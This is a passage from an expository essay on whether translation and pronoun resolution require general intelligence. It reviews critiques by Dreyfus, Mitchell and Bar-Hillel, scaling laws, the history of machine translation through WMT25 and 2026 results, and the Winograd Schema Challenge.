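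This is a good argument against adding parts, because no programmer can list goldenrod in advance along with everything else that might matter. It is much weaker against computers in general, because it assumes that a program has to store each fact as a separate item and check the items one by one. Training a large language model instead leaves traces of a huge number of facts spread across billions of numerical weights, and the word "goldenrod" in a question changes the calculation without any search through a list of allergies. Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer whose individual components do not carry out simple, easily described functions. That is a fair description of a neural network, although neural networks run on ordinary digital machines.

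Some of Dreyfus's expectations were wrong. He thought that digital computers would make only limited headway in chess and Go, and programs now beat every human player at both. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied with what he called "a budget of fallacies". He particularly enjoyed Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built robots that play it against people. A reviewer of Dreyfus's later book in The New York Review of Books raised a different objection, doubting that the field's early boasts and slow progress revealed much about its prospects. They probably didn't, because broken promises are weak evidence about the task, even if they are a reason to distrust the people who made them.

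Dreyfus also compared AI researchers to alchemists, who extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. But he added that people did eventually make gold from lead, after giving up alchemy and learning about chemistry and the atomic nucleus. In his analogy, then, a change of method made the goal reachable. He was attacking a particular way of working, and the comparison doesn't rule out steady measured progress across several such changes.

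### Mitchell on narrow success

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the first-step fallacy as the first of four errors behind overconfident predictions about AI. She describes it as the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. When people see a machine do something amazing in one narrow area, they assume that the field has moved closer to general AI. For example, commentators called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called its Watson system a first step into "cognitive systems".

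The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarizes a talk in which Mitchell explained why the error is so natural. When a program extracts information from texts, people say that it is "reading" them, and they then easily come to believe that it reads much as a person does. Someone who can find the date of a treaty in a text can usually also explain why the two sides signed it, but a program may only be able to find the date.

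Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks common sense is the obstacle that the supposed continuum leaves out. Her idea of common sense includes both knowing facts and using them to recognise new situations, predict what will happen in them and decide what to do. She thinks machines would need something like an infant's basic grasp of space, time, causes, objects and other agents, along with an ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies.

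She uses this to explain two different failures. The expert systems of the 1980s were brittle because the experts relied on common sense without noticing it, so it never got into the rules. Deep-learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers, often learn shortcuts. These are statistical associations that give the right answers on the training examples for the wrong reasons, and they fail when the situation changes. Adding rules and adding data had both produced systems that worked only within limits.

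Mitchell does not go as far as premise 2. She described it as a matter of debate whether more layers and more training data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. Her evidence is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it dates from mid-2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and one of her examples now supports her case less well. She cites a description of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a "step toward general intelligence", alongside the claims about Deep Blue and Watson. OpenAI went on to build much more general models on GPT-3's basic design, which nobody did with Deep Blue, so some successes that look narrow are first steps, even if it takes later work to show which ones.

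One of Mitchell's examples is also a problem for premise 1. She lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines, but translation is a standard example of an AI-complete task.

### Bostrom's claim and the LessWrong replies

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that common sense and natural language understanding have proved difficult, and that many people now think human-level performance on them is AI-complete. He says that anyone who built a system that understood language as well as a human adult would in all likelihood either have already built one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be very close to doing so.

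Bostrom doesn't argue for this at length, and the same chapter gives some grounds for caution. Chess turned out to need only surprisingly simple programs, and people have repeatedly been wrong about what machines would never do. He thinks AI practitioners more typically make the opposite mistake of underestimating how hard it is to make a system work robustly on real-world tasks.

In *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a discussion of the chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, whether they agreed that these tasks were AI-complete. A commenter called devi found the idea seductive but unproven. Devi wrote that the borrowed language of reductions makes it sound technical, but that nobody seemed to have described how to use a system with perfect language understanding to produce another that proved theorems or did philosophy. According to devi, the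 argument so far had been that language and AI in general are both very hard, so they must be the same problem.

Devi guessed that one could at least sketch a method, probably by teaching the system in English as one teaches a child. Suppose, for example, that the system gets a geometry textbook. If it understands English perfectly, it can explain every proof in the book. But to prove a new theorem, it has to find an argument that isn't in the book, and to become a better geometer, it has to change how it works based on what it read. Understanding the book may or may not give it those abilities. Devi suspected that the useful part of such a sketch would be the places where it fails.

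Devi also distinguished between tasks that programmers probably won't solve before they build AGI and tasks whose solutions they could fairly easily turn into AGI. For example, Devi didn't expect perfect translation before AGI, but was much less convinced that anyone could turn a perfect translator into a general intelligence. This matters to researchers choosing what to work on, because only a reusable solution would be a shortcut to AGI.

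It also exposes a gap in premise 1, which is about what a task requires, not when somebody will solve it. Accurate weather forecasts a month ahead might arrive after AGI simply because the problem is hard, but that wouldn't mean forecasting requires general intelligence.

Another commenter, mvp9, replied that language by its nature reaches into all aspects of thought, so a machine can't have one without the other. This is a better defence of premise 1 than just observing that both problems are hard. But mvp9 then made an exception for translation, saying that programs might one day do it perfectly by recognising patterns in an enormous collection of translated text, without understanding it. If pattern recognition could be enough for perfect translation, which certainly seems to need understanding, it might be enough for conversation too.

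Elsewhere in the thread, mvp9 called language understanding AI-complete "in a rather trivial sense", because matching a competent speaker requires most of that speaker's other abilities. Like Yampolskiy's proof about the Turing test, this claim is close to a truism. A third commenter, John_Maxwell, was looking for the weakest argument in each chapter of the book, and for this chapter he chose the assumption that AI-completeness is real.

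KatjaGrace had also asked how to judge how much work remains before human-level AI. The commenter billdesmedt suggested distinguishing approaches that can be extended indefinitely from those that "max out" after an impressive start. His example of the second kind was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. The first-step fallacy does not provide this distinction, but it can be quantified for systems built by adding parts.

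### The long tail in numbers

Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf, says roughly that the second most common word in a large text appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose that requests to a digital assistant follow the same pattern and come in a million types. The share of requests that belong to the k commonest types is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000).

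For k = 1,000 this is 7.49 ÷ 14.39, or about 52%. Now suppose that a team adds ten types every working day, or 2,500 a year, beginning with the commonest:

| Types covered | Share of requests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 68% | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 84% | 40 years |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 400 years |

Every tenfold increase in the number of types adds 16 percentage points to the share of requests the assistant can handle. It could handle half of all requests after five months, but getting to 99% would take about 866,000 types and nearly 350 years. At five months, the team's manager might reasonably expect to finish within the year.

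The figures depend on the assumptions. With ten million types instead of one million, the most common 100,000 would cover only 72% of requests. But if frequencies fell off faster, in proportion to 1/rank^1.2, the most common 10,000 of a million types would cover 91%. Requests to a bank's telephone line may follow this steeper pattern, since most callers want one of a few things, and a team might nearly finish a system for handling them by hand.

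A system that generalises doesn't need a separate part for every type of request. If the 10,000 most common types make up 68% of requests, and a system trained on them handles 95% of those requests and 80% of the rest, its overall success rate is 0.68 × 95% + 0.32 × 80%, or about 90%. A hand-built system that covers only those types can handle at most 68% of requests.

This result depends on the trained system handling 80% of unfamiliar requests. If it handled only 20% of them, its overall success rate would be about 71%, and most of its advantage would disappear. Mitchell's worry about shortcuts is about this success rate on unfamiliar requests. A long tail doesn't by itself stop a learning system, but it makes success on unfamiliar inputs extremely important.

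Hand-written parts can generalise too, if they combine. A hundred actions, a hundred objects and a hundred conditions give a million possible requests, such as "Remind me to ring the plumber when I get home", and our team could write those 300 parts in six weeks. But parts tend to interfere with each other. "Call" means one thing with "a taxi", another with "a meeting" and another with "a truce". There are 44,850 ways to pair 300 parts, and each pair that interferes needs its own rule, so the team would still face a long tail of exceptions.

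### The case for scaling

Some researchers expected bigger networks to overcome this problem well before there was much evidence that they would. Mitchell quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought that understanding documents at a human level would probably take trillions of connections, as in the brain. The biggest networks at the time had billions, but he was confident that "the hardware people" would make up the difference.

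The best-known historical argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton's 2019 essay. Sutton helped develop reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computing power had worked best by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while but then held them back, and programs based on search or learning overtook theirs.

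Sutton's history supports premise 2 if "small steps" means adding parts. It counts against any general claim that scaling runs into a barrier, because several methods that looked crude did much better when computers became faster. But none of his examples ended in general intelligence, and a chess program with a thousand times more computing power only gets better at chess.

Scaling laws made the case more exact. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the loss of a language model changes with its size. Loss is a penalty for bad predictions, and it is low when the model gave a high probability to whatever came next in the text. They found that, as long as data and computing power weren't the bottleneck, the loss L followed

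L ≈ (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, called parameters, and N_c is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, which is about 0.84, so the loss falls by 16%. Another tenfold increase cuts it by 16% again.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in 2022. They found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their own model had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It beat a model four times its size that had used about the same computing power on far less text. They fitted the loss with

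L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. More parameters shrink the second term and more data shrinks the third. The 1.69 stays however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

These laws describe steady progress in one quantity, and a follower of Dreyfus could say that loss only measures the monkey's height above the ground. The usual reply is that predicting text well takes many other abilities. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective novel that reveals the culprit at the end. To predict the name, a model has to follow the plot and weigh the clues. This is close to mvp9's point that language reaches into all human thought, which was first a reason to think that language was too hard for a narrow program but is also a reason to expect that a program trained only on language won't stay narrow. The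 laws can't settle this question because they predict the loss but not which abilities come with it.

### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. On some arithmetic tasks, scores stayed close to zero as models grew and then climbed steeply. If abilities arrive this way, a flat score is poor evidence that a method has reached its limit.

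In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it scores 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 90% per digit it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model's accuracy on single digits may have improved smoothly while its score hardly moved and then rose sharply. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

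Partial credit isn't always the right measure. A total with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so for some purposes the jump is what matters. Still, neither view gives premise 2 much support. If Wei and colleagues are right, small increases in scale can produce large gains in ability, and if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, ability itself often grows in small steps. Whether those steps can reach general intelligence is a separate question.

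### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI head Sam Altman made a confident case for scaling. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the gains are continuous and predictable. On this account, each equal improvement requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If raising spending from $10 million to $100 million produces a certain improvement, the next improvement of the same size requires raising it to $1 billion.

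In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was only about current approaches, so respondents could give that answer and still expect steady progress by other methods.

Sutton himself had doubts about large language models. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he complained that they learn from what people have written rather than from their own experience. He expected systems that do learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of his bitter lesson. Two months later Sutskever told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He didn't believe that another hundredfold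 increase in scale would transform everything, and he thought that models generalised dramatically worse than people. In the example of the digital assistant, his claim would mean that the success rate on unfamiliar requests was still too low.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put more weight on the record of past progress. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he pointed to about a decade of rapid improvement. If it continued, which he granted was not certain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Dreyfus would have recognised this reasoning, but a ten-year trend across many kinds of task is much better evidence than one early success, especially when it has already passed several points at which critics expected it to stop. The methods also changed over that period. For example, developers added training on problems with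 checkable answers and let models compute for longer before replying. Amodei's record is therefore stronger evidence for steady measured progress than for scaling alone.

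## Machine translation

People have been trying to automate translation since the late 1940s, using four different methods, so there is a long record for testing the argument about small steps. In 1960, long before anyone wrote "AI-complete", the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published a famous argument that translation could not be fully automated. Dreyfus took the phrase "first-step fallacy" from him. MIT had appointed Bar-Hillel in 1951 to study what computers might do with language, although the historian Hutchins notes that he never wrote a translation program.

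### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) argues that it is not feasible for a machine to translate as well as a qualified translator without anyone correcting its work. In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A translator working into French has to choose between *stylo*, a pen for writing, and *parc*, a playpen. English readers understand "pen" as a playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

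Grammar doesn't show whether "pen" means an enclosure or a writing tool in Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," because "The ink was in the pen" has the same structure but needs a different translation of "pen." Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested looking at the surrounding words, and at more of them if the meaning was still unclear. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. A whole book about John and his toy box might never mention that toy boxes are bigger than fountain pens, since everybody who reads it knows that already.

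Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why one couldn't just give the machine the knowledge it needed to translate. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them.

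Bar-Hillel's argument is a good one against typing in the facts one by one, but it doesn't show that translation is impossible in principle. A program that stores the number eight and a rule for comparing numbers can produce all the facts about the chairs. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make such inferences. He objected only that nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would, which was true in 1960. Elsewhere in the same text he says only that the goal is out of reach for the foreseeable future, and his argument supports that claim much better than his claim about any "imaginable" program.

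Bar-Hillel didn't know how often such sentences occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a service that promised human quality would need a person to correct its output. He also warned of what others had called the "80% fallacy". Researchers who had cut the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty thought they had nearly finished. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, with a few percent always out of reach. The long-tail calculation in the previous section shows the same problem for a digital assistant.

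Some researchers responded by lowering the target. Masterman (1959), who led a language research group in Cambridge and knew the example before its publication, defended translation that was fully automatic but only "reasonably idiomatic". She proposed to find what Bar-Hillel's awkward sentences had in common and deal with that. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with the critique and asked what goals were realistic. Bar-Hillel had already argued in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the long survey to which the demonstration is an appendix, that partly mechanised translation of high quality was commercially attainable in the near future.

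### Hand-written rules

The first programs used dictionaries and rules that people wrote by hand. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought that machine translation in important fields might work within five years, or even three. The obvious way to get there was to keep adding words and rules.

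Ten years later, the American agencies funding this work asked for an independent assessment. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and recommended spending money on linguistics and on tools for human translators instead. American funding largely ended. The report is evidence that a decade of adding rules had gone badly, but it doesn't show that translation needs a mind, because the committee was judging the systems of its day. The loss of funding also meant that nobody could find out how far another decade of adding rules would have taken those projects.

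Work on rule-based translation continued elsewhere. Systran, a system that grew out of the Georgetown research, translated Russian for the US Air Force from 1970 and later worked for the European Commission. Météo, which Canada adopted in 1977, translated English weather forecasts into French. It was very successful at this restricted task because forecasts use a small vocabulary in a few fixed patterns and seldom contain ambiguities that take general knowledge to resolve. Researchers had no shared test in these years, so there is no reliable figure for how much each batch of rules improved the results.

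### Statistical translation

In the late 1980s a group at IBM stopped writing rules and started counting. This was a new method. To translate an English sentence e, their kind of system looks for the French sentence f with the highest value of

P(f) × P(e | f).

The system estimates P(f), the probability of f as a piece of French, from French text. It estimates P(e | f), the probability that e is the English translation of f, from documents that exist in both languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament.

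Suppose that "dans le parc" is 200 times as common in the French text as "dans le stylo", partly because *parc* also means "park". Suppose too that "pen" is ten times as likely to be the English for *stylo* as for *parc*. Together, these ratios favour *parc* by 20 to 1, so the system translates the sentence about John's box correctly without using any information about size. But early systems used only the previous word or two when they estimated P(f), so this one would also choose *parc* for "The ink was in the pen", wrongly placing the ink in a playpen. Bar-Hillel, whose survey has a section on the "overestimation of statistics", would not have found this method convincing.

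In 1990 the IBM group tested an early version, with a vocabulary of about a thousand common English words, on 73 French sentences and judged 48% of the translations acceptable. After that, much of the progress came from scaling. In 2007 a team at Google estimated P(f) from as many as two trillion words. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Doubling the text added about half a point for some kinds of text and much less for general web pages. Progress was steady, but even at the better rate, gaining five points would take about a thousand times as much text.

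### Neural translation

The next step was another new method, neural translation, which uses one network instead of separate tables of words and phrases. The network reads the source sentence, turns it into lists of numbers, and produces the translation word by word. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google used this method to reach 34.8 BLEU on English-to-French news, compared with 33.3 for a statistical baseline.

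The gain was larger when Google rebuilt its public translation service around a neural network in 2016. Bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old statistical system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new method closed 60% of the gap with human translators in a single step. The test sentences were short, simple and shown without context, which favored the machine.

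A year later, researchers at Google published the Transformer, a network design that lets every word in a passage influence how the network treats every other word. They built it for translation, and it scored more than two BLEU points higher than the best previous systems on English to German. Most later advances in translation, and nearly all large language models, rely on some form of this design.

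These systems produced fluent text but could still lose the meaning of a simple sentence. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave Google Translate a passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". It translated the phrase into French as "sa voiture et sa voiture". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the translation no longer showed that one car was his and the other hers. A human translator would notice this and express the contrast another way.

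### The dispute over human parity

About six weeks after Hofstadter's essay appeared, Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Its researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the system and for human translators. Bilingual raters saw one sentence at a time and scored its translation out of 100. The best version of the system and a new set of professional translations both averaged about 69, while the translations supplied with the test set averaged about 62.

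Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk ran a new comparison later that year with Microsoft's published translations. They asked professional translators which of two versions, one human and one machine, expressed the Chinese more accurately. Some comparisons used single sentences and others whole articles:

| What the raters compared | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
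| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

For single sentences, the raters showed no statistically significant preference between the human and machine translations, which agrees with Microsoft's result. For whole articles, they preferred the human translations by a statistically significant margin. When they judged only how well the English read, they preferred the human translations even for single sentences, and more clearly for whole articles.

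The unit mattered because some errors are visible only across sentences. Suppose an article names a company five times, and the system picks at random between two equally good English forms of the name each time. Each sentence is correct by itself, but the chance that all five names match is only 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. Otherwise, a reader may think there are two companies. Chinese also often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so the English translation has to supply "he", "she" or "it", and the clue may be three sentences back. (Working out what a pronoun refers to later became a separate test of common sense.) A system that translates one sentence at a time has to guess, and a rater who sees only that sentence can't penalise a wrong guess.

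In the same year, Antonio Toral and colleagues found that half of the "Chinese" test sentences had also been a problem, because people had translated them from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and the evidence for parity disappeared when the researchers kept only sentences originally written in Chinese. They also found that professional translators were better than other bilingual raters at telling human and machine translations apart. Microsoft had met its own definition of parity on its own test, which was a restricted version of news translation.

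### Large language models

The move from earlier neural systems to LLMs combined scaling with a new way of training. The earlier systems learned from pairs of translated sentences. An LLM learns from text of every kind, most of it in one language, and picks up translation in the process, though developers often add translation examples afterwards. Encouraged by the scaling laws, developers also made the networks far larger. An LLM can take in a whole article, so it can keep a company's name the same throughout.

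The best public comparison comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that all but one of the outside teams used generative language models. The organisers also entered NLLB, a neural system that Meta built purely for translation. Raters scored its translations from English out of 100, giving it 24.1 for Icelandic, 53.5 for Serbian and 75.6 for Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6, 94.2 and 94.9. These gaps overstate the gain from switching to LLMs, because the NLLB model was fairly small and Meta had designed it for single sentences.

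By 2026 some developers were also using more computing power on each translation. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an LLM writes a series of drafts, each meant to refine the last, and LLM judges then compare the drafts in pairs and vote for the best.

### Machines against human translators in 2025

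The WMT25 organisers had learned from the parity dispute. All the source texts were originally in the source language, raters could see the surrounding document, and for news, speech and social media the organisers picked passages that a program had predicted to be hard. For most language pairs, raters marked each error and then gave the passage a score out of 100. The averages below are comparable only within a row:

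| Translation | Human translators | Best system | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→Icelandic | 87.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 |
| English→Estonian | 83.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 |
| English→Japanese | 89.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 |
| English→Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 |
| English→Maasai | 9.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 |
| English→Bhojpuri | 92.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 |
| Czech→Ukrainian | 90.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 |
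| English→Ukrainian | 87.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 |
| English→Czech | 84.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 |
| English→Serbian | 88.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 |
| English→Chinese | 82.1 | Algharb | 88.4 |
| Czech→German | 82.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 |
| English→Russian | 70.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 |

Two more language pairs were scored on a different scale. Human translators came first on Japanese to Chinese and tied for first on English to Korean. Overall, they were in the top group for six of the 15 pairs, and at least one machine beat them on each of the other nine.

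The "human translators" here were agencies doing ordinary professional work. Kocmi and colleagues point out that nobody had checked these translations as carefully as a sworn translation or a published novel, and the Russian ones seem to have been weak. The choice of raters may also matter. Professional translators, with some linguists among them, rated six of the 15 pairs, and the human versions came top or joint top in five. Students, researchers and paid bilingual speakers rated the other nine, and the human version won only one. The languages differ too, so the raters may not be the cause, but the pattern fits what Toral's group found in 2018.

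Speech was the hardest type of text. For English to Russian, the top score was 77.0 on speech, about 84 on both news and social media, and 94.8 on fiction. The speech passages came from automatic transcripts of online videos, and these transcripts contained mistakes. The high fiction score is weak evidence that fiction is easy to translate, because the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers hadn't selected for difficulty, and because scoring by marking errors rewards a correct translation even if it loses the author's voice.

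One researcher re-examined 40 documents translated from English into Serbian, marking good passages as well as bad ones. Gemini made fewer errors than the human translators, but the humans produced more passages that departed from the English wording while keeping its meaning and sounding completely natural. These passages made up about 4.2% of the humans' words and 3.5% of Gemini's. GemTrans, a middling system, had a higher share than both, at 5.7%, but made many grammatical mistakes.

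Systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender, and sometimes wrote in the wrong language. Several produced standard Arabic when the task was Egyptian Arabic, and raters marked them down. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for Egyptian Arabic on automatic scores, but human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100. The same system led the automatic ranking for all but one of the language pairs and did noticeably worse with human raters, perhaps because its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it. Dreyfus's worry about rising scores applies directly to such a system.

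Machine translation can fail badly for languages with little data, such as Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Systems often produced Swahili instead of Maasai, and Kocmi and colleagues call the results largely unusable. But the human translations also scored under 10, and the four raters hardly agreed with one another, so Gemini's lead of 0.2 is not meaningful. Several systems did well on Bhojpuri, which also has little data. Icelandic has far more, yet the best system trailed the human translation by ten points.

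### Scores from 2026

By 2026, developers were running out of room to show improvement on older tests. Cohere's report *North Small Translate* (2026) describes WMT24++, a test set that extends the 2024 material, as mostly "solved" by the top systems and significantly easier than the 2026 test set.

In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team used LLM judges to examine 5,000 real-world translations by the company's previous model. That model scored about 92 out of 100 on a standard benchmark for translation to and from English, but 56% of its real-world translations contained at least one accuracy problem, and 21.2% omitted or added something. The new model cut the share with omissions or additions by 74%, which would bring it to about 5.5%.

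The same report suggests that the gap for languages with little data is closing. On 64 such languages paired with Chinese, Tencent's score rose from 63.9 to 91.5 in one generation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 93.8, almost the same as its 94.1 on better-supported languages. These scores call for caution because the sentences have been public since 2022, so the models may have been trained on them, and because LLMs again did the scoring. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that an LLM judge may score translations too high when they stay close to the source and too low when they make the freer choices people make. Human judgement is also unreliable here. When ten professional annotators compared pairs of translations for the Hunyuan team, they agreed with the experts' verdict only 54.7% of the time on average.

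### Whether translation needed general intelligence

By 2018, a Microsoft system that could only translate had matched professional translators on single news sentences, so this restricted version of the task does not require general intelligence. In the 2014 LessWrong discussion, mvp9 had guessed that pattern recognition on a huge collection of translated text might be enough, and it was enough for this version.

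The translation of whole documents gives the necessity claim some support. The systems that now match human translators at it grew out of LLMs, which can do many other things, so translation may have become good only when machines became more general. But these systems are still limited. Algharb, which beat the human translators from English to Chinese, is a specialised version of an LLM with 14 billion parameters. Shy-hunyuan-MT has 7 billion, and it beat the human translators into Russian, Czech and Serbian even after the human raters had marked it down. Few people would credit either with the whole range of human abilities, so ordinary professional translation seems to require much less than general intelligence.

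The necessity claim could still hold if the standard is to match the best human translators on every kind of text. A translator of poetry may need to know what it is like to be bereaved, and a court interpreter may need to realise that a witness has misunderstood a question. WMT doesn't test for either ability. But this standard requires a much rarer skill than Bar-Hillel's, which was the work of a qualified translator. LLMs do interpret "pen" as a playpen in his example about John's box. The sentence is famous, so they may have read the answer, and "The trampoline was in the pen" would be a fairer test.

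The earlier systems are evidence against the sufficiency claim. In 2016, Google's translator could turn "What is the capital of Peru?" into French, but it had no way of treating the question as a request for an answer. Parts of translation systems did prove useful for other tasks. In 2017, Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce took the part of an English-to-German system that processes the source sentence and fed its output to new networks, which then did somewhat better at tasks such as judging the tone of a film review and answering questions about a paragraph. But each task needed its own network and training examples, so this was far from easily turning a translator into a general intelligence.

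In 2018 OpenAI took half of the Transformer, the translator's design, and trained it from scratch to predict the next word in thousands of books. The result was GPT, the first in the series of models that led to ChatGPT. A solution to translation therefore helped to produce far more general systems, but not in the way that the sufficiency claim describes, because the developers reused the design without anything the translator had learned. The same design has since proved good at recognising photographs and predicting the shapes of proteins, so its success with language owes little to anything special about translation.

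## Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading pronouns

Like "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example, many pronouns can only be interpreted with knowledge that isn't in the text. The best-known example comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers must be using what they know about councils and protests. They know that a council might refuse a permit if it fears violence, and that it has reason to fear violence from demonstrators who advocate it.

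In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test made of such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas. A program sees one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and chooses between two answers. Guessing scores 50% on average. To pass, a program must come close to the human score, which should be nearly 100%.

### Levesque's reasons and conditions

Levesque meant his test as an alternative to the Turing test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern accepted Turing's idea of judging machines by their behaviour but doubted that free conversation was the right behaviour to judge. A machine in the Turing test has to pretend to be a person, for instance by inventing parents, and it can dodge questions. In the Loebner competition, which used a short version of the test, programs filled their five minutes with jokes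 and canned small talk, and judges could disagree about the same transcript. A schema has one right answer, so a computer can mark it, and the program being tested can't change the subject.

Levesque and colleagues also considered a simpler test, reading distorted numbers. They rejected it because a program trained on an enormous collection of such numbers might do as well as people, and because the task was too narrow to support a general conclusion. Critics later raised much the same objections to Winograd schemas.

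A good schema has an answer that ordinary readers see at once, ideally without noticing the ambiguity. The special word must make sense with both candidates, which rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant. The schema should also be "Google-proof", meaning that obvious statistics from a large collection of text do not give the answer. A schema in which a racecar zooms past a school bus "because it was going so fast" fails this condition because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

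Using pairs rules out some other tricks. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong.

Levesque and colleagues thought that a program would need common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else to pass the test. They thought the most likely way to succeed was to write this knowledge in a formal language and give the program procedures for reasoning with it. They also thought a major advantage of the test was that it allowed incremental progress. Researchers could start with schemas that a ten-year-old can solve, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and work up to Winograd's. They could also add one domain at a time.

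The strongest conclusion considered in the 2012 paper is that a program that passed the test would very probably be thinking in the full sense that we reserve for people, which is close to the sufficiency claim. The paper prefers a weaker conclusion, that the program would very probably be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

### Results from 2016 to 2023

The only contest took place in 2016. The first round had 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, which were easier to collect than schemas. According to *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' web page at NYU, the best entrant got 58% right, so the organisers awarded no prizes and did not hold the second round. People score about 90% on similar problems.

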